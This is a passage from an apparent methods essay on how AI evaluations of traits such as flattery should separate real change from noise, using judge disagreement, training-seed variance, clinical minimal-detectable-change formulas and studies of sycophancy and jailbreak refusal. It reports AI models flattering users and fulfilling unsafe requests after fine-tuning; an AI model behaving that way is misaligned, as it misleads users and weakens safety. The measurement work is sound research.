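Messing's most relevant example uses AILuminate, a public safety benchmark. Four AI systems each answered 36 of its test prompts. Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 items, each a prompt and one system's reply. Each of three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every item safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 judgements cost about $12.

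The largest component, 43.9% of the total variance, came from judges disagreeing about particular items. They differed little on the overall share of safe replies, which was 94%, but they disagreed about which replies were unsafe. Residual noise made up another 28% and general differences between items 18%. Wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%, so perfecting the judge's instructions would have done little to reduce the variance.

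Messing then treated each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature as the only one a researcher had used. The usual 95% interval contained the average over all combinations in only 80% of cases. Intervals that accounted for the other components contained it in 93%.

The decision study projected what other designs would achieve:

- Twice as many items would cut the variance of the average by 38.7%. If all of the variance shrank with the number of items, the cut would be 50%, so roughly a quarter of it doesn't.
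- Using one judge instead of three would increase the variance by 106%.
- Five more repeats of every judgement would cut it by less than 0.1%.
- Compared with one judge and one wording, three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design would take off only another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

These percentages probably don't carry over to other evaluations. When Messing analysed the same labels on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the share due to judges disagreeing about items rose from 44% to 87%. The share also depends on which judges are used, and better judges don't necessarily agree more. In a separate check, it was 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 23.8% for the original three.

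The study also leaves out two of the sources of variance in the flattery example, rollouts and training seeds, because the judges always saw the same saved replies.

The invented developer has only one judge, so its noise study can't detect this kind of disagreement. If the judge is unusually strict on certain scenarios, that strictness adds to the scenario component when it affects both models, and to the scenario-by-model component when it affects only one. The developer's results therefore measure flattery as this judge scores it. The developer could find out how much that matters, with little extra work, by having two more judges grade the saved transcripts.

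A noise study can be small. Messing compared a full study of 54,000 judgements with a subset of 4,050 on another task, rating the political leaning of texts. The subset ranked the main sources of variance almost identically. Its projection of the full design's variance was 5.8% off for judgements that compared two texts, but 25.5% too low for ratings from 1 to 5. Messing suggests treating projections from a small study as accurate to within 20% to 30%.

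The noise study can also show which transcripts a person should read. Messing took 50 replies that nine people had also rated and sorted them by how much their labels varied across judges, wordings and temperatures. The labels matched the majority of the human raters every time in the third that varied least, and 55% of the time in the third that varied most.

### Training the same recipe again

The training seed is the most expensive source of variation to measure and the one with the least evidence. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning large models is so expensive. Studies that compare several seeds often use only three.

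Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

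Re-evaluating a finished checkpoint does not show how much results vary between training runs. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) trained a model to answer in a certain style and found that it also gave more stereotyped answers. The increase ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points across three seeds, roughly a twofold difference. Evaluating one checkpoint a second time changed its result by only 0.013 points.

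Two other studies found that training runs add a good deal of variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one recipe with new seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report, although its benchmark measured ability rather than a disposition. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 150 small models failed to refuse harmful requests. It attributed 49% of the variance to the pretraining data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed used in later training.

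None of these studies scored flattery, or any similar trait, on a scale from 1 to 10, so a developer can't look up a suitable value for the training-seed variance and has to estimate it by repeating its own training recipe with different seeds. Suppose the invented developer does five training runs, tests each checkpoint once on the same 100 scenarios, and finds that the five average scores have a variance of 0.0525. Rollout and regrading noise accounts for 1.25 / 100, or 0.0125, and the remaining 0.04 is the training-seed component.

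An estimate from so few runs is rough. If the averages follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one with five runs, and about half to six times with three. With so few runs, it also helps to report how many moved in the same direction. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes this count as a more robust summary than the average change when results differ this much between runs.

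### The error in a before-and-after difference

With the five components, the developer can calculate the error in the drop from 3.2 to 2.8. The general case is a comparison of two recipes, such as training on answers with the flattery edited out and training on ordinary answers. The developer trains K checkpoints with each recipe, and every checkpoint goes through the same n scenarios once, with one grading each. The average for one recipe then contains these errors:

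- Training seed: 0.04 / K, because the average covers K runs.
- Scenario: 2.25 / n, because it covers n scenarios.
- Scenario-by-model: 0.36 / n.
- Rollout and regrading: (1.00 + 0.25) / (K × n), because every run has a new rollout and a new grading for each scenario.

When the developer subtracts one recipe's average from the other's, the scenario error disappears, because both recipes faced the same scenarios. The other errors are independent, so the difference contains them twice:

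variance of the difference = 2 × [0.04 / K + 0.36 / n + 1.25 / (K × n)]

If the claim is only about two particular checkpoints, the variance has no training-seed term and K is 1. With 100 scenarios, the variance is then 2 × (0.0036 + 0.0125) = 0.0322. The standard error of the drop is the square root of this, 0.18, and the developer can use it to calculate the smallest change the evaluation can detect.

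Using the same scenarios for both models keeps the standard error at 0.18. With a fresh set of 100 scenarios for each model, the scenario component would remain and the standard error would be 0.28. The developer would then need about 240 scenarios per model to get back to 0.18.

For a claim about the recipe, adding scenarios soon stops helping:

| Claim | Standard error with 100 scenarios | Standard error with 10,000 scenarios |
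|---|---|---|
| Two fixed checkpoints | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Two recipes, one training run each | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Two recipes, five training runs each | 0.17 | 0.13 |

With one training run per recipe, the standard error of the difference between two recipes cannot fall below 0.28, the square root of 2 × 0.04. The training-seed variance of 0.04 matters more here than the much larger scenario variance of 2.25, because the scenario variance cancels out of the comparison, while the training-seed variance shrinks only with more training runs.

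The formula includes the scenario-by-model term because the developer wants to draw conclusions about flattery in situations like these 100, and another 100 would give a somewhat different drop. If the developer cared only about these exact scenarios, the term would disappear and the standard error for two fixed checkpoints would be 0.16.

The formula also assumes that the same scenarios are unusually hard or easy for all checkpoints from one recipe, so more training runs don't reduce the 0.36. If scenario difficulty varies somewhat between checkpoints, that variation partly averages out over several runs, and the formula slightly overstates the error.

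## Calculating the smallest change the evaluation can detect

The invented developer can use the results of its noise study to calculate the minimal detectable change (MDC) for its flattery score. Clinical researchers do this with three short formulas, which need some care when applied to a language model instead of a patient.

### The clinical formulas

The calculation starts with the standard error of measurement:

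SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores in a group of patients. Reliability, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences between the patients. The rest, 1 − reliability, comes from error. Multiplying this share by the total variance gives the error variance, and the square root of that is the SEM, in points on the scale. In Jacobson and Truax's worked example, the SD is 7.5 and the reliability is 0.80, so a fifth of the variance is error and the SEM is 3.35 points.

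A change involves two measurements, each with its own error. The error variances add up, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times the SEM, or 4.74 points. If nothing has changed and the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of differences lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The smallest detectable change is therefore:

MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

In the example this is 9.3 points. The reliable change index uses the same quantities to assess one particular change:

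reliable change index = change / (√2 × SEM)

Jacobson and Truax's hypothetical patient goes from 32.5 to 47.5. This 15-point change gives an index of 3.16, well above the limit of 1.96. The two formulas always lead to the same conclusion. Blampied explains in *Reliable change and the reliable change index* that the threshold in points is a property of the measure, while the index is a score for one person.

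The conventional figure of 1.96 gives a false alarm in 5% of unchanged cases. Blampied notes that neuropsychologists often use 1.645 instead, which raises this to 10%. The usual threshold also misses many real changes. If a model's true flattery dropped by exactly the MDC, the measured drop would fall short of the MDC half the time. McAleavey (2021), in *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, considers the index the best method in only a few situations, largely because it is so insensitive to real change. When a measured change is below the MDC, the evaluation has not detected a change, but one may still have occurred.

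### Thresholds for the flattery score

The invented developer's noise study estimated the error variances directly, so the developer doesn't need a reliability coefficient. For one checkpoint's average over 100 scenarios, the variances add up to 0.0161. The SEM is the square root of this, 0.127, and the MDC is 1.96 × 1.414 × 0.127, or 0.35. The drop of 0.4 is larger than the MDC, and its index is 2.2.

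The same drop is not detectable under every design:

| What the developer compares (invented example) | SEM | MDC | Is a drop of 0.4 detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints, same 100 scenarios | 0.127 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Two checkpoints, a different 100 scenarios for each | 0.196 | 0.54 | No |
| Two recipes, one training run each, same 100 scenarios | 0.237 | 0.66 | No |
| Two recipes, five training runs each, same 100 scenarios | 0.119 | 0.33 | Yes |

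In the second and third rows, the developer would have to report a drop of 0.4 as undetected, because the error includes the full scenario variance in one row and the training-seed variance in the other.

The last row treats the training-seed variance as known. If the developer estimates it from those ten training runs alone, the estimate is uncertain, so statisticians replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier, here about 2.3. The MDC then rises to roughly 0.39, which an average drop of 0.4 would barely exceed.

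The developer can quickly check these figures for two fixed checkpoints without a separate noise study. Subtracting the new score from the old one in each scenario gives 100 differences, whose standard deviation should be about 1.79 in the example. Dividing this by the square root of 100 gives the same standard error of 0.18. The check doesn't measure how much another training run or another judge would change the result.

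Anand uses the same formula for benchmarks that a language model scores, but adds a term for error from a judge that scores a particular system too high or too low. With a single judge, the smallest detectable difference between systems stayed between 0.40 and 1.09 points on a 0–5 scale, even with unlimited test items. The flattery example leaves out this term, so 0.35 is too low if the judge gives higher scores to the retrained model's style.

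Each repeat also has to be a new judgement. Anand's study sent its requests through a service that stored earlier replies, and at first 99.8% of the repeated judgements came back as exact copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. An MDC calculated from such copies would be far too close to zero.

### Why reliability doesn't carry over

A published reliability coefficient can't replace the noise study, because it depends on how much the tested group varies as well as on the measurement error. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, calls the amount of noise *absolute reliability* and the usual coefficient *relative reliability*. University students vary less than the general population of their age, so the same test can have a lower coefficient among students even if it measures each of them just as precisely.

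Suppose the invented developer runs its suite on two groups of models. One group comes from many companies, and its true flattery averages have a standard deviation (SD) of 1.0. The other consists of checkpoints from a single recipe, with an SD of 0.2. The error variance is 0.0161 in both groups, but the reliability is 0.98 in the first and 0.71 in the second. Each group's own reliability and SD give the correct MDC of 0.35. If the developer combines the first group's reliability with the second group's SD, the MDC is 0.08, and most chance fluctuations look like real changes. The opposite combination gives an MDC of 1.50.

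*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* shows how much a reliability coefficient can change while the judge stays equally accurate. In a simulation, the judge made errors on 4.72% of its yes-or-no verdicts, and this rate stayed constant while the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the responses became more varied in quality. When the judge's error rate rose from 10% to 20% and the responses also became more varied, the coefficient stayed at about 0.45.

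An error in points is more useful than a reliability coefficient for working out how far apart two scores need to be. The two judges that Yagubyan tested had reliabilities of about 0.58 and 0.77, and their error was about 0.6 points. Using that error in the MDC formula, two single scores would have to differ by about 1.7 points, while the average gaps between competing answers were 0.19 to 0.36.

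A test with low reliability can still detect a change in an average. Krajcsi's example is the Stroop task, in which people say the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. The mismatch slows people down so consistently that a small study can detect the delay, yet the size of the effect often has low test-retest reliability, in part because it varies so little between people. Similarly, retraining that reduced flattery by 0.4 in every scenario would be easy to detect, even though the drop wouldn't distinguish one scenario from another.

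The SEM is more stable than the coefficient, but it can also change. De Vet and colleagues describe it as fairly constant across populations in classical test theory, while Blampied stresses that it is an estimate for a specific sample and setting. Blampied's caution fits language models better because their scores vary less near the ends of a scale. The developer should therefore repeat the noise study when the suite or the judge changes.

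### One exam question at a time

A developer could use the design of Cacioli's study of exam accuracy to find out which flattery scenarios have changed. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 2,000 multiple-choice questions drawn equally from physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and a question's score was the share of correct answers.

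To estimate reliability, Cacioli repeatedly split each question's ten answers into two random halves and checked how well the halves agreed. The reliability coefficients ranged from 0.966 to 0.996, which gave thresholds of 0.167 for the Llama pair and 0.107 for the Qwen pair. Since scores move in steps of 0.1, a question counted as reliably changed if its number of correct answers rose or fell by at least two.

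Qwen's overall accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. Of the 652 questions that were not always right or always wrong, accuracy improved on 47% and fell on 39%. The Llama pair showed the same pattern with smaller shares. Llama's new version did worse in physics and Qwen's did worse in law, although each did better in the other three subjects.

Cacioli also tested the Llama pair as many benchmarks do, with one answer per question at a temperature of zero. This method flagged 329 questions as changed, but the index classed 83 of them as unchanged. The method also missed 179 of the 425 questions that the index classed as changed. Cacioli writes in the abstract that single answers falsely flagged 25% of unchanged items, but 83 is 25% of the *flagged* questions and only about 5% of the unchanged ones. The comparison also treats the index's classifications as correct, so its accuracy depends on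 the threshold.

The threshold is too low for many of the questions. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, ten answers give a score with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10, or 0.025. The difference between two such scores has twice that variance and a standard error of 0.22, which is already more than 0.167. The table shows what happens to questions on which the model hasn't changed at all:

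| Chance of a correct answer | Standard error of the difference | Correct threshold (1.96 standard errors) | Share moving by 0.2 or more by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.44 | 50% |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 46% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 24% |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1% |

For the hardest questions to predict, the false-alarm rate is therefore about ten times the intended 5%.

The cause is the same population problem as before. Llama 3 got 906 of the 2,000 questions wrong every time and 524 right every time. The scores of these two groups are far apart and don't vary at all on repetition, so they raise the reliability. Cacioli then removed 1,048 questions at the extremes and applied the threshold to the noisier ones that remained.

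The study also appears to have combined figures from two groups of questions in the formula. The published SEM of 0.058 and reliability of 0.973 imply a standard deviation of about 0.35, but the 1,430 extreme questions alone would make the full set's standard deviation at least 0.40. Using the full set's standard deviation raises the Llama threshold to about 0.21, so a question would have to move by 0.3 to count. That may explain why the paper gives two totals of changed questions for the Llama pair, 591 and 426.

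Cacioli checked the results against chance with a *permutation test*, shuffling the version labels 1,000 times so that any real difference between the versions should disappear. In 95% of shuffles, the number of "reliable" changes in each direction was at most 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen. The actual counts were 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations for Llama, and 306 and 254 for Qwen. Chance could apparently produce most of these changes, including all of Qwen's deteriorations.

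These limits probably don't measure noise, however. They are almost exactly what a researcher would get by randomly swapping each question's ten old answers with its ten new ones as a block. This swap keeps the size of every change and randomises only its direction. Qwen's 560 changed questions would then split into about 280 improvements and 280 deteriorations, and about 5% of shuffles would produce more than 299 improvements. Llama's limit of 229 fits a total of 426 changed questions, although the counts that Cacioli compares with it add up to 591. The test can show whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not whether there were more changes than noise would produce.

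A rough calculation from the published reliabilities suggests that about 250 of the 952 remaining questions, roughly a quarter, would have moved by 0.2 or more even if nothing had changed between the two Llama versions. The paper counts 591, well above that. The average move across the 952 questions was 0.31, compared with roughly 0.1 expected from noise alone, and the average for Qwen was 0.67. The main finding, that a small average gain can hide large changes in both directions, therefore seems right, but the count of changed Llama questions is probably too high.

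The hypothetical developer has only one rollout per scenario from each model. With a rollout and regrading variance of 1.25, the MDC for a single scenario is 3.1 points, so a fall from 7 to 3 would exceed it. But about one unchanged scenario in 100 would move that far by chance, so the developer can expect about one such change in its suite of 100 scenarios even if none has really changed. Testing many traits at once creates the same problem. With ten rollouts per scenario from each model, the MDC for a single scenario would fall to about 1 point.

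### Regression to the mean

Extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones even when nothing has changed, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. A very high score usually comes from both a high true value and an upward error, and the error is unlikely to recur.

In Cacioli's Llama comparison, 163 of the 454 questions with the lowest starting scores reliably improved and none deteriorated. Of the 187 with the highest starting scores, 105 deteriorated and none improved. Cacioli attributes this asymmetry to regression to the mean, but argues that regression can't explain why one model family declined in physics and the other in law. The exclusion rule probably contributed too, because it removed questions that started at zero and stayed there, so every remaining question that started at zero had gone up.

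Jacobson and Truax give a formula for estimating a true score that allows for regression:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose the hypothetical developer picks a scenario in which the old model scored 8, when the average was 3.2. Real differences between scenarios have a variance of 2.25 + 0.36 = 2.61, out of a total of 3.86, so the reliability of one score is 0.68. The estimated true score is 0.68 × 8 + 0.32 × 3.2, or about 6.4. If the developer ran the old model on that scenario again, without retraining it, the expected score would be 1.6 points lower.

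A developer that retrains a model because of the scenarios where it scored worst, and then retests only those, will therefore see an improvement almost regardless of what the training did. Averaging over all 100 scenarios avoids this problem, as long as the developer didn't select the old model for its unusually high score or the new one for its unusually low score. If it did, it can rerun the chosen models and use only the new scores in the comparison. It can reuse the same 100 scenarios, because the aim is to replace the lucky or unlucky rollouts.

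### Political shifts and run-to-run noise

Researchers can also compare a change with the noise directly, without a reliability coefficient. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) did this for political leanings. Five models each answered the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, four times in each of three languages (English, Spanish and French). The researchers calculated how far each model's position shifted between languages in each run, then took the standard deviation of the four shifts.

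The largest shift occurred when GPT-3.5 answered in French instead of English, moving 4.8 units to the economic right. The standard deviation of this shift across runs was 1.09, also the largest in the main comparison. Levy Yeyati and colleagues separately resampled the statements to see whether a shift depended on a few of them. Every shift that held up at the 95% level in this check was more than twice its standard deviation across runs.

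This comparison is stricter than it looks because the reported shifts are averages of four runs. Their standard error is half the standard deviation, so twice the standard deviation equals four standard errors. The extra margin is useful because four runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, which raises the usual multiplier from 1.96 to 3.18.

The two checks can disagree. Mistral Large moved 1.3 units to the economic left in French, about four times its standard deviation across runs, but the interval from resampling the statements ran from −3.2 to 0.9, which includes zero. The shift is detectable on this exact questionnaire, but it might not appear on another set of similar statements. The flattery suite also has two thresholds, but they are closer together, with an MDC of 0.31 for its exact 100 scenarios and 0.35 for similar ones.

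A shift can also pass both checks and still depend on the wording. GPT-3.5 moved 2.1 units to the right in Spanish, a shift that was robust to resampling and more than twice its run-to-run standard deviation. Rephrasing all three questionnaires by translating them into German and back reduced the shift to −0.03. Other shifts persisted, including GPT-3.5's large move in French, which shrank to 2.6. An MDC covers only the sources of error included in its calculation, and neither check had varied the wording.

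### Better estimates of the error

One remedy is to let the error depend on the score. In the invented suite, rollout and regrading variance might be 0.4 for scenarios with very low averages and 2.5 for those near the middle of the scale. With one rollout from each model, the MDC would be about 1.8 points for the low-scoring scenarios and 4.4 for the middle ones, so the fall from 7 to 3 would no longer count as detectable. The developer can estimate these variances by grouping the scenarios in its noise study by average score. Preferably, this would be the average over both models, so that an unusual result from one of them doesn't determine which group a scenario falls into.

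A score-dependent error can make the test stricter for some questions and more lenient for others. Cacioli ran a version with separate errors for easy and hard questions, found even more changes that counted as reliable, and concluded that the single threshold was conservative. That is plausible for questions with scores near 0% or 100%. The correct threshold at 99% is 0.09, so one extra wrong answer out of ten would count as a change. But the single threshold is clearly too lenient for questions with scores in the middle.

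Permutation tests don't assume that errors follow a bell curve, but the right way to shuffle the data depends on the claim being tested. To test the drop in the average, the hypothetical developer can randomly swap the old and new scores within each scenario, recalculate the average difference, and repeat this several thousand times. A difference of 0.4 or more in either direction should appear in about 3% of the shuffles. To count how many individual scenarios have changed, the developer needs several rollouts per scenario and has to shuffle individual rollouts between the two models within each scenario. Swapping all of a scenario's rollouts together could reverse the direction of the change but would leave its size the same.

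Running an unchanged model repeatedly checks the error estimate even more directly. Anand generated two further sets of answers from each of twelve systems under identical settings, so the true difference between paired results was zero. The invented developer could run its old checkpoint through the suite five times and compare all ten pairs of averages. Differences above 0.31 should be rare, and if several pairs exceed 0.31, the noise study has underestimated the error. These reruns can't show whether the judge is biased towards one of the two models, because its bias towards the old checkpoint would be the same in every run.

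For claims about individual scenarios, a *hierarchical model* is usually the best choice. It estimates the changes in all scenarios together and pulls each estimate towards the average change, more strongly where the data are noisy. The calculation resembles Jacobson and Truax's formula for true scores. In the invented suite, the single-rollout changes have a variance of 3.22, of which only 0.72 comes from real differences between scenarios, so their reliability is 0.22. If the measured fall is 4 points, the estimated fall is 0.22 × 4 + 0.78 × 0.4, or about 1.2 points. If the same measured fall were an average over ten rollouts from each model, the estimate would be about 3.1 points.

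*Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* notes that hierarchical models improve test-retest reliability over simpler methods only when the size of the error varies from one case to another. If every scenario were equally noisy, the model would shrink all the estimates toward the mean by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. The noise in flattery scenarios probably varies enough for a hierarchical model to help, since scenarios with middling scores are much noisier than those near the bottom of the scale. Cacioli likewise suggests replacing the single threshold with a hierarchical model or one designed for counts of correct answers.

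## Deciding how large a change has to be to matter

The invented developer's flattery score fell by 0.4 points, slightly more than the smallest change its evaluation can detect, 0.35 points. To judge whether a change is large enough to matter, medical researchers check how far a score typically moves when an anchor, such as patients' own ratings, shows a small change.

### From an anchor to a threshold

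A good example comes from Kawahara, Taira and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal important differences of EORTC QLQ-C30 for metastatic breast cancer patients*. The questionnaire in the title asks cancer patients 30 questions about their quality of life and converts the answers into 15 scales from 0 to 100. The researchers used data from 154 patients in a Japanese drug trial and proceeded in four steps:

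1. Choose an anchor. Two, four and six months into treatment, patients rated how their overall health, their worries and the time they spent in bed or a chair had changed since the start. Each question had seven possible answers, with "unchanged" in the middle. As a second anchor, clinicians rated how active each patient was.
2. Check that the anchor correlates with the score. The researchers required a correlation above 0.3 between the anchor and the change in a scale.
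3. Group the patients by the anchor. Those one step away from "unchanged" counted as slightly better or slightly worse. Those two or more steps away dropped out, because their change was more than minimal.
4. Compare the groups. The MID for improvement is the average change among the slightly better patients minus the average change among the unchanged ones. The MID for deterioration uses the slightly worse patients instead.

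The second step matters because an anchor unrelated to the score would sort patients at random. Every group would then have about the same average change, and the MID would come out near zero. A weak anchor also tends to make the threshold too low, though by less.

Eight of the 15 scales yielded a threshold. These are five of them, with two statistical rules of thumb for comparison:

| Scale | MID for improvement | MID for deterioration | Half a standard deviation | One SEM |
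|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of life | 9 | 10 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Role function (work and daily activities) | 15 | 17 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Emotional function | 9 | 7 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Social function | 9 | 12 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| Fatigue | 7 | 10 | 10.8 | 8.9 |

Fatigue had to worsen by 10 points before patients called themselves slightly worse, but an improvement of 7 points was enough for "slightly better". For emotional function, it took a larger change for patients to report feeling slightly better than slightly worse. Kawahara and colleagues conclude that improvement and deterioration need separate thresholds. That seems sensible, though the individual gaps are uncertain because only about 20 patients at each visit reported a slight improvement in overall health.

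*Practical issues encountered while determining Minimal Clinically Important Difference in Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Woaye-Hune, Hardouin and colleagues, 2020) compares several other ways to do the fourth step. The original method of Jaeschke and colleagues uses the average change in the "slightly better" group, without subtracting anything. Another approach is to find the threshold that best separates the groups. For each possible threshold, the researcher adds the share of slightly better patients at or above it to the share of the other patients below it, then picks the threshold with the highest total.

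These methods can give quite different answers with the same data. Zhou and colleagues treat choosing the dividing point between unchanged and slightly better patients as a classification problem. They prove that if the two groups' changes have the same symmetrical, single-peaked distribution apart from their averages, the best dividing point is halfway between those averages. If the unchanged patients' average change is close to zero, the dividing point is only about half the average change of the slightly better patients.

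### Rules based on the spread of scores

Distribution-based rules don't need an anchor. The most common ones set the MID at half a standard deviation, 0.2 standard deviations or one SEM. They are quick to calculate, which probably explains much of their appeal.

The breast cancer study seems to support them, since most of its thresholds for change within a group were between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations. But Kawahara and colleagues accepted an anchored estimate only if it was at least 0.2 and less than 0.8 standard deviations, so some of this agreement comes from their selection rule.

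Woaye-Hune and colleagues compared anchor-based and distribution-based methods on a general health score from 393 patients in a French trial. The anchor-based methods gave a smallest important improvement of 4 to 7 points. The distribution-based rules gave values from 3 to 26 points, with no way to choose among them without the anchors. Only two of those rules, 0.2 and one third of a standard deviation, agreed with the anchor-based estimates.

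The basic objection is that these rules measure spread, not importance, much as de Vet and colleagues argued. Zhou and colleagues cite a guide in the medical journal *JAMA* that advises against using them to set an MID at all.

The problem is worse in AI evaluations. In the invented example, half a standard deviation of the single scores is 0.98 points and one SEM is 0.13, so the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than seven. The drop of 0.4 would be important by the SEM rule but trivial by the half-standard-deviation rule. The SEM also depends on how many scenarios the developer can afford to run. With 10,000 scenarios it would be 0.013, and a drop that no user could notice would count as important.

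Using half a standard deviation has a different problem, because the developer has to decide whose spread to use. Medical researchers use the spread among patients, and the counterpart of a patient here is arguably a model, not a scenario. The example's group of models from many companies had a standard deviation of 1.0, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The checkpoints from a single recipe had a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives 0.1. The threshold therefore differs fivefold even though the same people use the model in both cases.

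### Which anchors to trust, and whether one MID exists

Because no method is clearly best, some researchers recommend *triangulation*, which means estimating the MID in several ways and reporting a plausible range. This is reasonable when the estimates come from several good anchors. Including distribution-based estimates is harder to defend, because they would pull the range towards a number that isn't based on what patients value.

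The anchors also deserve different weights. In the breast cancer trial, patients' ratings showed changes earlier than clinicians' ratings. After two months, the change in overall quality of life correlated at 0.69 with patients' answers about time spent in bed or a chair, but only at 0.14 with the clinicians' activity rating. Kawahara and colleagues therefore recommend patients' ratings, and they gave more weight to anchors with higher correlations. Woaye-Hune and colleagues point out that the usual minimum correlation of 0.3 is only a rule of thumb.

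But patients' ratings depend on memory. Someone who feels well today may report an improvement because they have forgotten how they felt six months ago. One check is whether the ratings correlate more strongly with the change in score than with the score at a single visit, as they mostly did in the breast cancer trial. Rai, Yazdany and colleagues (2015), in *Approaches for estimating minimal clinically important differences in systemic lupus erythematosus*, suggest asking patients whether they want a different medication now, which doesn't rely on memory.

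A more basic doubt is whether a questionnaire has a single true MID. Rai and colleagues expect people to disagree about what it is. A patient may care about being able to do an essential task, a doctor about the prognosis, society about the patient's return to work, and an insurer about closing the claim. They report a suggestion that patients should judge changes in physical function and quality of life, while doctors may be better judges of disease activity.

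The threshold also depends on where people start. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of shoulder pain in which patients with mild pain often wanted a larger reduction before they called it meaningful, because they expected to recover completely. The threshold may also vary by country. The Japanese patients' role function had to fall by 17 points to count as slightly worse, compared with 6 points in an earlier study of mostly European patients. Kawahara and colleagues think people in the two regions may judge their health differently, but the earlier study also relied on clinicians' ratings, so the difference could come from the anchor.

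These objections count against treating a published MID as a fixed property of a questionnaire. They are less damaging to an MID reported with details of who judged the change, its direction, the starting level and the decision it was meant to inform, all of which a developer has to choose anyway.

### Anchors for a model's traits

Nobody seems to have published an anchor-based MID for flattery, deception or a similar trait in a language model. The closest precedent comes from machine translation. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) studied how large a difference in an automatic quality score has to be before human raters agree that one translation system is better than another. They sorted 6,530 pairs of systems by the size of the difference and calculated how often the score and the human ratings favoured the same system.

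On BLEU, an older metric based on the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, a difference of 2.34 points corresponded to 80% agreement, and no difference was large enough for 90%. Agreement also depended heavily on whether the systems were related. When one system was an improved version of the other, a 2-point gain corresponded to about 90% agreement, but for unrelated systems the same gain corresponded to about 55%, barely better than chance. A developer that compares versions of its own model should therefore set its threshold using pairs of versions rather than a leaderboard of unrelated models.

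This method is limited as a guide to importance because it uses only the direction of the human ratings, and people can agree that one system is better while finding the improvement trivial. Kocmi and colleagues leave open how large a difference justifies accepting a new system.

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) provides another partial precedent. It used ten human listeners to decide when a voice-native model, which processes speech directly, counts as perceiving a speaker's tone. Nine listeners were reliably better than chance, with hit rates 26 to 38 percentage points above their false-alarm rates. The tenth listener's gap was only 8 points. The study set its threshold at 10 points, which separates the nine from the tenth, although any figure between 8 and 26 would too. The threshold is based on human performance, but it concerns what a model can perceive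 rather than how it tends to behave.

For a trait such as flattery, a developer has at least four candidates.

**Blinded readers.** People read conversations from two models, without knowing which is which, and say whether one is noticeably more flattering. The readers make the judgement, but the developer influences it by choosing them and wording the question. This anchor is cheap and easy to explain, but it misses differences that readers don't notice. In *What's the Difference?* (2025), 50 people compared two sets of ten short texts by language models, where each pair of sets had one systematic difference. Fewer than 60% noticed when the doctor's gender differed between the sets, and only 25% noticed when the words for crops differed. Readers would probably do even worse with deception, because a successful lie looks like an honest answer.

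**User outcomes.** The developer measures what happens to people who use the more flattering model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as allocating investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants stated their initial leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, talking to it moved decisions an average of 0.22 standard deviations away from people's initial leanings and improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer.

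The researchers also tested a version instructed to be more sycophantic, which raised the 29-point gap to 59 points. This weakened the moderating effect, but decisions were still not detectably more polarised than those of people who hadn't used a chatbot. Whether the extra sycophancy mattered therefore depends on the comparison. For a developer choosing between two versions of a model, the relevant comparison is between the two chatbots, which clearly differed. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that low user ratings can sometimes be a sign of flattery, despite OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o.

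An experiment like this bases the threshold on users' decisions rather than their opinions. But short economic tasks don't show how flattery affects someone in a crisis, or someone who talks to the same model every day for a year. The experiment also takes far more time and money than a panel of readers.

**Expected harmful events.** When the worry is rare but severe flattery, the developer can estimate how many people it would harm:

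harmful events avoided per year = relevant conversations per year × fall in the rate of severe flattery × chance that a severe case causes serious harm

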